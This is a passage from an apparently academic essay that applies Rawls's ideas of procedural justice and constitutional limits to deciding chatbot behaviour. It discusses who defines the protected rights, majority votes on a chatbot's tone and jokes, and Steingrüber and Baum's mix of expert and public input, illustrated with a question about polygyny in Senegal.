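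Within R, the vote settles the matter. Rawls called such cases only quasi-pure because the vote doesn't define what is right. The losers may still think the result is wrong, but they can't show it from principles everyone shares.

Whoever defines R has a lot of power. A company could describe its commercial interests as rights and keep anything that might hurt sales off the ballot. Rawls recognised that entrenched minorities often use constitutional limits on majorities to protect unfair advantages. He allowed such limits only if they apply to everyone equally and protect people's other liberties enough to outweigh the loss of political freedom. Economic benefits don't count towards outweighing that loss, so protecting sales would not justify a limit.

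People also disagree about rights. If R excludes every specification that allows demeaning jokes, the 60% who want the jokes never get to vote on them. If R includes some of these specifications, the targets' protection depends on how many people support it. Rawls thought violations of basic liberties are often obvious, but that reasonable people differ about economic and social policy. This suggests limiting the list of rights to the clearest cases. Helping a government track down its critics would violate a right on that list, but writing a demeaning joke might not.

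Steingrüber and Baum worry that anything everyone can accept will be too little to regulate AI, and that adding more rules would again impose values on people. The mixed view can reasonably reply that the shared rights only have to exclude the worst outcomes. A vote supplies the remaining rules, and people who dislike them at least had a fair say. That may satisfy stakeholders who lose a vote about the chatbot's tone, but it is less likely to satisfy someone whom the majority has allowed the chatbot to mock.

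Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgment with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies. Someone has to identify the relevant reasons, judge their strength and combine them, and different people could do different parts. For example, the public could list the reasons and experts could add any that are missing.

For the request about polygyny in rural Senegal, economists could check the claims about its advantages, and stakeholders could decide how much attention the response gives its drawbacks for women. Steingrüber and Baum leave open which questions should go to experts. If a developer also treated the effects on women as a technical matter for economists, the women in those marriages would lose their say on the part of the answer that concerns them most.
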